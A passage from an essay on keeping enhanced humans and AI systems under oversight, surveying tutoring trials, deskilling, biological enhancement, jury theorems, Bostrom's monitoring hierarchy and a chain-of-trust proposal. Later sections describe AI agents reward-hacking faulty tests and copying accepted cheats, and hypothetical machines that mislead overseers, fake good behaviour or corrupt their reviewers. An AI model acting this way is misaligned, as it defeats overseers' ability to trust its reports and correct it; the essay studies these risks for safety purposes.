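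| Trial | Students | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Eight weeks | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Pupils below grade level in 18 schools | Two years | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | One semester | −0.37 SD in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |
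| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Three semesters | +0.32 SD in exams without AI |

In Sierra Leone, the researchers assigned classrooms at random. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. An outside company wrote and administered the tests. The average gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

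Stronger pupils gained more. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started one SD above average would have gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below average only about 0.06 SD. Overseers would probably be strong students, so they might gain more than average. But using the tutor across a whole population could widen the gap in ability between people as well as raise the overall level.

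The Tennessee pupils had an AI tutor that did not give them answers, but they seldom used it. Although 96% tried it, the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those that other studies had found for Khan Academy without AI, so the gains may come from the practice itself. By comparison, the average human tutoring programme raises scores by about 0.3 SD.

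Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, gives good reasons to doubt the apparent evidence from the Maryland result that AI tutoring harms students. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors finished the semester with it set to guide students instead of just answering them.

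Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD. If it came entirely from the 15% who used the chatbot, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 SD, enough to take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class, which seems very unlikely. Having the chatbot available may have changed how instructors taught or how other students behaved, or the two groups of 15 instructors may already have differed. The trial is better evidence that providing a chatbot is not enough than that using one is harmful.

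Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so the frequent users may just have been more motivated.

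The trial by Li and colleagues is the most encouraging for retained skill, because the students took supervised exams without AI. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Others had AI play a customer or manager whom students had to question. The design cannot show which tools worked, and instructors who built a tool for their own class may also have thought harder about how they taught it. The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate.

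AI already seems to match human tutors in a short lesson. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) had 2,383 people spend an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then answer new questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. People taught by AI improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. People taught by humans improved by 0.6 points more than those taught by AI, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent. One AI tutor cost less than seven cents a session. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the study does not show how much they remembered later.

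Northcutt and colleagues, who work at the company Handshake AI, also ask when teaching could become self-sustaining. They set three conditions for what they call recursive human self-improvement:

1. The technology makes people more capable.
2. More capable people are better at using the technology.
3. Their better use of it leads to consistent further gains.

They tested only the first, but the other two matter most for the alternating procedure, in which each round is supposed to make the next possible.

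All these trials also taught material that people already understood, with answers that someone could check. Overseers in a later round might need to learn about a discovery that only the newest machine understands. That machine would then be both their teacher and the system they were overseeing. If it were dishonest, it could teach the subject in a way that hid its mistakes. Having the previous round's machine check the lessons would help, but only as far as that machine could follow them.

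### Losing skill to the assistant

Using a machine can also leave people less able. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied this in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors did without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction.

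The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 patients, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying for overseers, who also look for rare problems while a machine points some of them out.

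AI can also keep beginners from developing a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the work. People who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than people who had it do the work for them.

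*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice but worse in a later exam without it. Students who used a version that guided them without giving away answers avoided this harm, but did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI.

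Oreopoulos and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practice problems and assigned some of them an AI tutor. To give pupils a reason to think, they required some to get three answers in a row right before moving on, so copying one answer from the tutor would not be enough. A week later, among pupils under this rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practised than those without it, though the difference was only marginally significant. Pupils with the tutor also worked more slowly, which suggests that a tool that builds skill may look worse on measures of output.

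Teaching people how to use an assistant may also help. In a field experiment with university students, Gallegos found that guidance on using a course assistant for learning raised final-exam scores by 0.21 SD and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points. Gallegos attributes the gains more to this guidance than to students adopting the assistant.

These studies mostly involved students and lasted from a week to a few months, so they did not test whether the same methods would preserve an expert's skill over years of daily AI use. A sensible precaution would be for overseers to do some of their reviews without the machine and track their error rates on those, as the colonoscopy researchers did. If the rates rose, they could do a larger share without it.

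### Brain implants

A *brain-computer interface* records brain activity and translates it into commands for a computer. Some can also send signals back to the brain. The best results so far come from people who have lost an ability. Willett and colleagues (2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*) enabled a woman with a paralysing disease to produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. This is a medical advance, but a person who can already talk would gain nothing from it.

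AI helps decode the signals, and it could help design better electrodes. It can do less to shorten the surgery trials, in which doctors have to watch for infection and for implants that stop working. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post that argues for this route, estimated that a substantial upgrade was about 15 years away. Most commenters were less optimistic. One replied that even if working prototypes existed, just adapting and testing them for people could take 15 years. Another, who had left a neuroscience doctorate, expected substantial enhancement to take 50 to 75 years.

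Shulman, another commenter, objected to the mechanism itself, arguing that people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they can exchange information with a computer. An AI that is trying to help can already understand a person through speech, and an untrusted AI should not have direct access to anyone's brain.

Kitamura (2025) finds a similar limit using a simple model in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. Kitamura assumes that a person can give genuine consent only if the decisive thinking happens in their own brain, and that the brain can exchange no more information with a machine than it can process. Under these assumptions, a more powerful machine adds computing power without increasing how much the person can really decide. The same would apply to an overseer who has to approve a new machine.

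Kitamura suggests adding organoids, which are brain tissue grown from stem cells. This would raise the limit because the tissue would become part of the brain, but it would also pose a growing risk to the person's sense of identity. The argument is theoretical, with no experimental evidence, and its conclusions follow almost directly from its assumptions. But it identifies a useful question to ask about any implant, which is whether the person does the extra thinking or only receives its result.

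### Drugs

Stimulants change the chemical signals between brain cells. People can take them today, but the gains are small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults and found that modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved mental performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, by 0.21. Amphetamine had no clear overall effect. Because the effects of these drugs last only hours, taking one is more like using a tool than making a lasting change to the brain.

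Drugs may even make hard thinking worse. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people a stimulant or a placebo before a puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but their choices became less productive. An overseer affected in the same way would spend more effort on a review without finding more errors.

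AI could search for compounds that work better and predict which ones are toxic, but people would still have to take the compounds long enough to reveal slow side effects. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks slowing age-related mental decline would be easier than raising intelligence above its normal peak. Slowing that decline could let experienced overseers keep their judgment for longer, but it wouldn't make anyone more capable than the best people are now.

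### Genes and embryos

Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. To raise an adult's intelligence by editing them, doctors would have to deliver many edits safely to a large part of the brain, which they are far from being able to do. Musunuru and colleagues (2025) designed a gene-editing treatment for one baby in about six months, but it corrected a single fault and worked in the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

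Many of the relevant genes may also act while the brain is forming, so editing them later might have little effect. Shulman makes this point about enhancing adults generally, and estimates that genetic engineering would take decades to make a difference.

*Embryo selection* avoids the need to edit anything. Parents create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory scores each one by adding up the estimated effects of its variants, and the parents choose the highest. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

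gain = 15 × √(R² / 2) × k

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and R² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. Dividing by 2 reflects the fact that siblings differ less than strangers. The last term, k, is how many standard deviations the best of a group of embryos is expected to be above their average. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Share of differences explained | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos |
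|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 20% | 7.3 points | 11.9 points |

Even these figures may be too high, because scores for intelligence usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then. Companies have since started selling intelligence scores for embryos, but the children are too young for anyone to have confirmed the gains.

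AI could improve the scores used to choose embryos, and it might help scientists make eggs from other cells, which would give parents many more embryos to choose from. But each round would still take a generation, because AI cannot make children grow up faster. Someone born in 2027 would be unlikely to oversee anything before about 2050.

### Brain emulation

*Brain emulation* means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy could run faster than the original, or in many instances at once. Shulman thinks this could be far more powerful than an implant, because developers could keep improving an emulation step by step.

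*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the roughly 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion, around 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each connection behaves, so even a complete map of a human brain would not be a working mind.

AI has already helped a great deal with brain emulation by tracing neurons through millions of microscope images, which people could never have done by hand. Shulman expects advanced AI to develop emulation quickly, and thinks it is a relatively promising project for the first such systems. But he warns that partial knowledge of how the brain works could help people build a new kind of AI before anyone can copy a particular person. That would speed up progress in machine intelligence instead of human intelligence.

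If emulation worked, it would be the only route here that could quickly provide many very capable overseers. A thousand copies of one expert could review a thousand parts of a machine's work, but they would share that expert's blind spots. People would also have to decide whether an altered copy still had the original's values.

### Which gains would help an overseer

An improvement helps with oversight if it lets someone catch an error they would otherwise have missed. Faster output helps only if people spend the saved time checking. Better knowledge of a subject could help, because an overseer can compare the machine's claims with what is already known. Skill at finding faults is more directly useful, but it suffered most among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. A larger working memory might also help with problems that cannot be split among helpers, but none of the biological routes has produced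 a large gain of that kind in healthy people.

No study appears to have raised people's ability, taken the tool away, and then measured how well they catch errors in a stronger system's work. Recchia, Xu, Carro and their colleagues measured people's judgment while help was available or just after a debate on the same question. The tutoring trials measured lasting skill, but they used school and university tests. Shen and Tamkin came closest, but their quiz tested knowledge of a software library rather than the ability to review a more capable model's work.

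Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to three months of AI tutoring in a technical subject or to ordinary study. Both groups would then review, without AI, work by a model that outperforms them. Half of the work would contain known errors, and the other half would be correct so that reviewers couldn't score well by rejecting everything. Testing both groups again six months later would show whether any improvement had lasted.

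Suppose the ordinary group judged 50% of the work correctly and the tutored group 60%. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 400 independent judgments per group. On the Elo scale that Engels and colleagues used for oversight, the improvement is about 70 points. If each new machine were 100 points better than the last at getting past its overseers, three months of tutoring would offset about 70% of that gain.

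The overseers would then need another gain of about that size in the next round. Tutoring may not provide it, because the first course could teach most of what is easy to learn. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the gains would continue, because too few classes used their AI tools for a second or third term.

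## Keeping a large population at the previous level as overseers

An enhancement could change people's values as well as their abilities, and they might not notice. Someone who has become more ruthless will probably find ruthlessness reasonable. The alternating procedure therefore keeps most people at the previous level in each round. The newest machine did not help to change their brains, so they can serve as a reference for what people valued before. Because there are many of them, they can check the same machine or person repeatedly. They also need the power to stop the next round or reverse the last one, because otherwise others could ignore their warnings.

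The reference matters most over many rounds. *Value drift* is a change over successive rounds in what the people or machines in the chain care about, and each step may be small. If the overseers at every level accept any change that looks minor, people at level 10 could have values that people at level 0 would have found repellent, even though nobody approved a large change. Only people still at level 0 can directly compare those values with their own.

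A written record might do this job more easily. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values almost perfectly for millions of years, with copies spread widely enough to survive any local accident. But somebody has to interpret the record when a question arises that its writers never considered, and the most capable interpreters would then be the enhanced people and machines under review. Living overseers can answer new questions themselves, but they change too. Over several decades, people at level 0 would raise children and hear a great deal from the levels above, so their views would drift even without enhancement. It would be sensible to keep a record as well, to show how far their views had moved.

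### A review panel without the enhancement

The closest published plan is Nick Bostrom's. In the passage on institution design in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom starts with well-motivated, human-like minds, such as brain emulations, and supposes that enhancing them might corrupt their motives. His safeguard works like this:

1. A small number of the minds receive a new enhancement.
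2. A review panel of peers who have not received it studies the effects.
3. If the panel is satisfied that the enhancement does not corrupt, the rest of the population receives it.
4. If the panel finds corruption, the affected minds get no further enhancements and lose their part in key decisions, at least until the whole system is advanced enough to readmit them safely. Bostrom also mentions pausing them or resetting them to an earlier state.

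He hopes that corrupted minds would be too small a minority to seize power or spread their corruption. The panel is only slightly less capable than the minds it examines. In this plan, though, most of the population stays behind only until the panel approves, and then moves up.

Bostrom sees a weakness in the tests, which the panel can validate only on minds of existing ability but must apply to more capable ones. Small steps and long trials help, but they take time that a project in a race may not have. A subtle flaw could still go undetected in every test and appear only once the minds were superintelligent. He therefore suggests that a panel of unmodified originals keep reviewing minds that have passed and since received several more enhancements, and that it keep the power to reverse those enhancements. This is the closest he comes to proposing a permanent reference population.

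A clever mind could also hide its goals during a trial. To guard against this, Bostrom proposes a standing hierarchy in which each level monitors a somewhat more capable one. Humans have the least ability and the most power. His example has one police agent for every two workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on. A thousand workers would need 500 + 250 + 125 + …, or nearly a thousand overseers, so oversight roughly doubles the cost of running the system. Each layer of overseers is half the size of the layer it watches, so this part of the plan does not rely on overseers outnumbering those they watch.

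These overseers rely on power instead. They record everything their subordinates say and do while staying hidden. They can pause, delete or reset a subordinate, test its loyalty with a simulated invitation to join a conspiracy, and perhaps read its thoughts. Very little of this applies to biological people, because doctors cannot reset a person to an earlier saved state and few people would agree to such surveillance. Even for emulations, Bostrom is unsure that the structure would hold if humans tried to undo many enhancements at once. He also leaves open whether an overseer must watch only the next level or later levels too.

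*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to serve the group's aims. Such a group could test one saved copy exhaustively, using staged situations and direct observation of its software, and then run any number of copies from the same state. Each copy would work for a short period, and a fresh one would replace it before its experiences could change its values. The paper addresses a related problem and does not propose that less enhanced minds watch more enhanced ones.

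Two groups that distrust each other could then enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. Each team member would have its own way to alert the outside world, and all outgoing messages would be short and public to prevent coded communication. The ideas useful for the alternating procedure are a reference that cannot drift and an alarm that no colleague can block. Shulman warns that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state.

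### What numbers can make up for

Biological overseers would have fewer of these powers, so they would depend more on their numbers. The classic argument for using many judges is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right with probability p. If p is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single judge, and adding judges brings its accuracy closer to certainty, but adding judges makes the majority less accurate if p is below one half.

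| How often each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

A large population can therefore turn weak individual judgment into strong collective judgment, but only if most people lean the right way to begin with. If a question is so far beyond the judges that they are guessing, a thousand of them are no better than one. Misled judges can do worse than guess, as people with false beliefs did before the debates in Carro and colleagues' study. A deceptive machine would try to mislead the judges, and it would not have to fool everybody, because lowering the average judge's accuracy from 55% to 45% cuts the collective accuracy of 101 judges from 84% to 16%.

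The theorem also assumes that errors are independent. People who went to the same schools, read the same news and use the same assistant tend to be wrong together. If r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is then right only about 75% of the time. A million judges with the same correlation are still worth only about 10. Lowering the correlation to 0.01 makes the original thousand worth about 91, which raises the majority's accuracy to about 97%.

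Once the population of overseers reaches a certain size, increasing the differences among them helps much more than adding people. They could train in different traditions, use assistants from different developers and write down their verdicts before talking to one another. None of this helps much if the machine gives all of them the same misleading evidence.

### When one alarm is enough

Majority voting also discards what only a few overseers notice. Some faults need to be found by only one overseer, because the others can check them once they are pointed out. For example, if one of 300 overseers spots that a trial report leaves out eleven patients, the other 299 can then check the report themselves.

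Suppose each of 300 overseers has a 1% chance of noticing a fault. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at least one notices 95% of the time. But if each overseer also has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, somebody raises one in 95% of sound rounds too. An alarm then gives no information about whether there is a fault. Under Armstrong's rule of starting again after any such alarm, 95% of sound rounds would end in a restart.

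The overseers could instead treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. That works if checking a reported fault is much easier than finding it, as it is with the missing patients. It works less well for a complaint such as "these people seem colder than they were", which another overseer might be unable to confirm or refute.

For complaints of that kind, the overseers could wait for several alarms before stopping a round. Suppose each overseer raises an alarm 3% of the time when there is a fault and 1% of the time when there is none. If the overseers judge independently, stopping after six alarms would halt about 89% of faulty rounds and only 8% of sound ones. The group would detect faults fairly well even though each overseer is a very poor detector. But adding overseers would not help detect a fault that no one at their level can see.

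### Two chess matches against the world

Chess offers a rare direct test of many weaker minds against one much stronger one. In two well-known matches, a world-class player faced a crowd that voted on each move.

| | Garry Kasparov against the World | Magnus Carlsen against the World |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to October 1999 | April to May 2025 |
| Size of the crowd | More than 50,000 people | More than 143,000 people |
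| Game | Ordinary chess | Freestyle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order |
| Time and voting | 24 hours a move; the crowd played the move with the most votes | The same |
| Result | Kasparov won after 62 moves | Draw after 32 moves, when the crowd gave check repeatedly and Carlsen could not escape |

Nearly everyone in either crowd would have lost quickly playing alone. Under the Elo formula, even a strong master rated 400 points below the champion could expect to score only about 9%. The World did far better, holding out for a long time in 1999 and drawing in 2025.

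Voting only partly explains how well the crowd played in 1999. Four young experts recommended moves, and people analysed the game together on a public forum, often using chess programs. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old master, became especially influential. When a delay kept her recommendation for move 58 off the website, the voters chose a weaker move. The crowd did well largely because it could recognise and follow its best members, which makes it more like the search party than Condorcet's jury. Kasparov later acknowledged that he had read the forum during the game, which let him see his opponents' plans. The machine would have the same advantage if it could read its overseers' deliberations.

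The matches are encouraging about oversight only in that they suggest numbers, time and good organisation can make up for a large gap in ability when both sides see the same information. Neither champion could hide a piece, misreport a move or change the rules, and the crowd always knew that its opponent wanted to win. Overseers, however, have to find out whether they face an opponent, using evidence that the opponent may have helped to produce. They also have to judge someone else's claims rather than choose good moves, as the crowds did. Two games are also a small sample.

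### A chain of people who each control the next

A crowd in a chess match faces only one gap in ability, but in later rounds of the alternating procedure, people at level 0 would depend on level 1 to tell them about level 2, and so on upwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a chain of this kind in the discussion of a forum post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. The post suggested training an AI to imitate a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of that AI would build one that could do six months of work, and the process would continue until an AI could do decades of work.

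Yudkowsky asked whether this was the theory in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people at 100, and so on up to 140, with the people at the bottom really in charge of a government and getting honest reports. Each step is large, since 20 points separate an average person from someone in the top 9%. The bottom group is also four links from the top and can inspect only the nearest link.

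The author accepted the picture but replaced "controlling" with "creating". The author uses "control" to mean restricting a system's options until it cannot act unsafely, and the people at the start of the chain could not do that to the minds at the end. But if each mind is trustworthy and can build a trustworthy successor, the last one will behave well even though it could act unsafely. Each builder only has to cope with a small change, and a varied population of builders could notice one another's faults.

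This makes the plan depend more on the first link in the chain of oversight, as the author agreed. Preventing the early systems from faking good behaviour would be most of the problem. Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at that first step, because an AI able to imitate him would already be capable enough to become dangerous.

Another commenter asked what the developers would do if they found a system scheming. Training it until the signs disappear would probably make it better at scheming. One reply was to use the signs only to decide whether to keep a model, and if they appear, to train a new one by a different method. That puts less pressure on the model to hide the signs, but the developers might still be unable to tell whether a method had removed the scheming or only the evidence of it.

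A critic also objected to the author's bet that ten copies with three months each could check the work of one mind with six months, arguing that some reasoning cannot be divided up this way. Others have made a similar objection to iterated amplification. The author conceded that the example was inefficient and said it was only meant as an illustration.

In the alternating procedure, the retained population is a backup that will seldom have to act if trust passes reliably up the chain. If trust fails, the population has to control people and machines more able than itself, and the author's reply does not explain how it could.

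People already manage a mild version of overseeing those who know more than they do. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) gives the example of legislators overseeing central bankers, who know far more about monetary policy. The legislators can see whether inflation is on target, require the bankers to testify and decide who gets the job next. These checks are largely independent, so a central bank that is secretive about its reasoning can still have to answer to a committee.

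Rost argues that this independence disappears when the gap is very large. Openness, questioning and sanctions all require overseers who can judge performance for themselves, so all three weaken together when overseers can't do this. The paper is about a superintelligent AI with authority over people, but the reasoning applies equally to very highly enhanced people. A chain with small gaps might avoid the problem between neighbouring levels, but level 0 would still face it with level 10.

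### If the overseers are copies of an AI

Machines could serve as overseers much more cheaply than people. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child cannot assess the candidates, but might get them to criticise one another and then check only the basics. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* similarly argues that several imperfectly aligned superintelligent systems could together suppress deception.

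Both arguments hold only if the systems do not all fail in the same way. Under the formula above, a thousand copies whose errors match perfectly are worth one judge. Copies can also learn bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test and invited agents to report a problem they could not solve. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

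| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

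The AI reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. Copies of a model can apparently catch each other's faults when those faults are easy to recognise on inspection. But rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading, because the next agent could still read it. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected work from the record would solve this.

Honest agents' warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. In a team with one cheater and an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Overseers may therefore achieve far more by objecting before a round is approved than afterwards, at least if the other overseers behave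 like these agents.

The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first copies appeared, 30% of the network was cheating when the honest agents kept quiet, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

Seeing an accepted cheat affected fresh copies much less. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This gives some support to Shulman's idea of regularly replacing each worker with a saved copy. The choice of model mattered even more, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty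 test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These agents were doing programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a team of AI overseers would go wrong by itself. Cheating has also spread between agents outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents that picked up exploits from one another through a message board. It found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it's unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

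Human overseers are susceptible to this too. Vaid based the experiments on psychological research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. But people have different upbringings and loyalties, and nobody can change them all with one software update. A group that combines people with models from several developers would probably be harder to corrupt than either alone.

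### What the overseers would need

Even numerous, independent overseers achieve nothing if they cannot see what is happening or act on it. They need the original records of training, tests and enhancements, because the people or machines under review write the summaries. They should also be able to run their own tests. Better access and better tools solve only the problem of hidden reasoning, though. Rost distinguishes this from reasoning that people could not follow even with every record available.

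The overseers' veto has to work in practice. Rost describes a European Union procedure in which national parliaments can object to a proposed law. If the objections account for at least a third of the votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may then keep it unchanged. In 2012, twelve parliaments used the procedure against a proposal on workers' right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but attributed the decision to a lack of support among governments. If the overseers' veto worked this way, it would not stop a round that still had its backers' support.

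A stronger arrangement would make stopping the default. The next round could not begin until the overseers voted to allow it, and their approval would expire after a fixed time. The people who want to continue would have to make the case for it, and delay or confusion would tend to keep the next round from starting. The overseers would also have to control something that the next round needs, such as the data centres or the supply of a drug. Rost adds that the overseers must be capable of using any override they hold. They could switch off a data centre, but they might not be able to safely undo a change to somebody's brain.

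Stopping an enhancement is also easier than reversing it. The overseers can take away an assistant or end a course of drugs, but they cannot remove what a person has learned or change the embryo that parents chose twenty years earlier. They would have to examine irreversible enhancements much more thoroughly beforehand.

The simplest thing overseers need is enough time to review the machines' work, and it is perhaps the easiest to lose. If one day of a machine's output takes a person twenty working days to review, each machine needs twenty reviewers to keep up, and forty if two people check everything independently. This workload is a stronger reason for a large population than Condorcet's theorem, because dividing up the reading helps even when people's errors are correlated.

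Overseers also need protection from those they oversee, since enhanced people may become their employers, doctors and political leaders. Secure pay, secret ballots and a right to publish objections would help against threats, but would do less to stop overseers from willingly giving up power to those who perform well. Rost expects legislatures to hand more and more tasks to a more capable authority because it performs well, with each transfer properly approved. In a crisis, the authority might exceed its powers, do better than anyone else could have, and receive approval afterwards. Overseers could lose most of their power in this way without anyone having broken a rule.

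### Who stays behind, and whether that is fair

Under this procedure, most people go without a valuable enhancement so that they can oversee those who receive it. If the wait is short, this is similar to waiting for a new medicine to pass its trials. Bostrom's plan works this way, because the majority receives each enhancement once the panel approves it. Keeping a reference group permanently at level 0 is much harder to justify, since its members would fall further behind with every round.

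Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else has an unchecked capacity to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. In this sense, enhanced people could dominate everyone else even if they were kind and well behaved. The usual remedy is to give the weaker party real means of contesting decisions, but Rost argues that political theorists have not yet explained what this could mean when the difference in ability is very large and permanent. A veto for the overseers is therefore a matter of fairness to them as well as a safety measure.

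The same standard also protects enhanced people. Overseers who could reverse someone's enhancement whenever they liked would dominate that person, so they would need published grounds for acting, and the person would need a way to appeal.

Letting people choose a lower level is easier to justify than keeping them there. Some may prefer an unaltered mind, and Rost cites the view that governing oneself has value even when a higher authority would get better results. Bostrom would staff his hierarchy with volunteers who may withdraw at any time. This rule is sound, but it would not make staying behind a free choice if all the good jobs went to enhanced people. Those who stay could fairly expect good pay, a share of the wealth that enhanced people produce, and medical treatment that does not depend on moving up. It would be cruel, for example, to withhold a dementia treatment on the grounds that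 it also improves memory in healthy people.

Volunteers who turn down enhancement, however, may distrust it more than the average person did before the first round, so they would raise more false alarms and represent the original values less well. A lottery would give a more representative sample but would force some people to forgo enhancement. Courts already draft jurors by lottery, though for days or weeks instead of a lifetime.

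A compromise would be to split the job between two groups. A large group, chosen partly by lot, could stay one level behind for a few years and then move up as others took its place. A much smaller group of volunteers could remain at level 0 for the long term. This group would shrink if its members were free to leave. If 10% left each year, 10,000 people would become about 3,500 after ten years. Over several generations, the group could renew itself only with people who had grown up unenhanced because of their parents' choice, and they would need the same right to leave once they became adults.

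## Deciding whether enhanced people can be trusted with the next round

At the end of a round, the people the new machine has just helped to enhance are best placed to judge it, because they can follow more of its work than anyone else. But if the machine has a hidden fault, it may have made them less able to find that fault or less willing to look for it, so trusting them with the next round means trusting the machine they have to check.

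### How a fault could protect itself

This could happen without the machine intending it. A model that has learned to please its graders might favour whichever treatment leaves people most satisfied with its answers. If a drug made people slightly more trusting, they would probably rate the machine's work more highly and report fewer problems, and both changes would look like success.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the machine has a serious fault, and ordinary overseers would find such a fault 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a fault drops to about 4%. Enhancement should raise their detection rate to 80%, so a clean review would leave a chance of about 2%. But if the fault also spoils the enhancement and detection falls to 20%, the true chance after a clean review is about 8%. That is nearly double the risk that remains after a clean review by ordinary overseers,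 though the enhanced overseers would believe they had halved it.

*The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) discusses oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray. It increases trust, sympathy and generosity, but perhaps only towards a person's own group. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a group if that person was of another race than if they were of the same race. Overseers who came to trust one another and their machine in this way might feel kinder but be worse at their job.

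The two philosophers want research into biological ways of making people more altruistic and just. They face a similar circular problem, which they call the bootstrapping problem, because morally imperfect people would have to decide how to use the treatment. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, thinks this defeats the plan. Rules written before the treatment would reflect people's moral defects, but treating people first would require supervision by an institution with the same defects.

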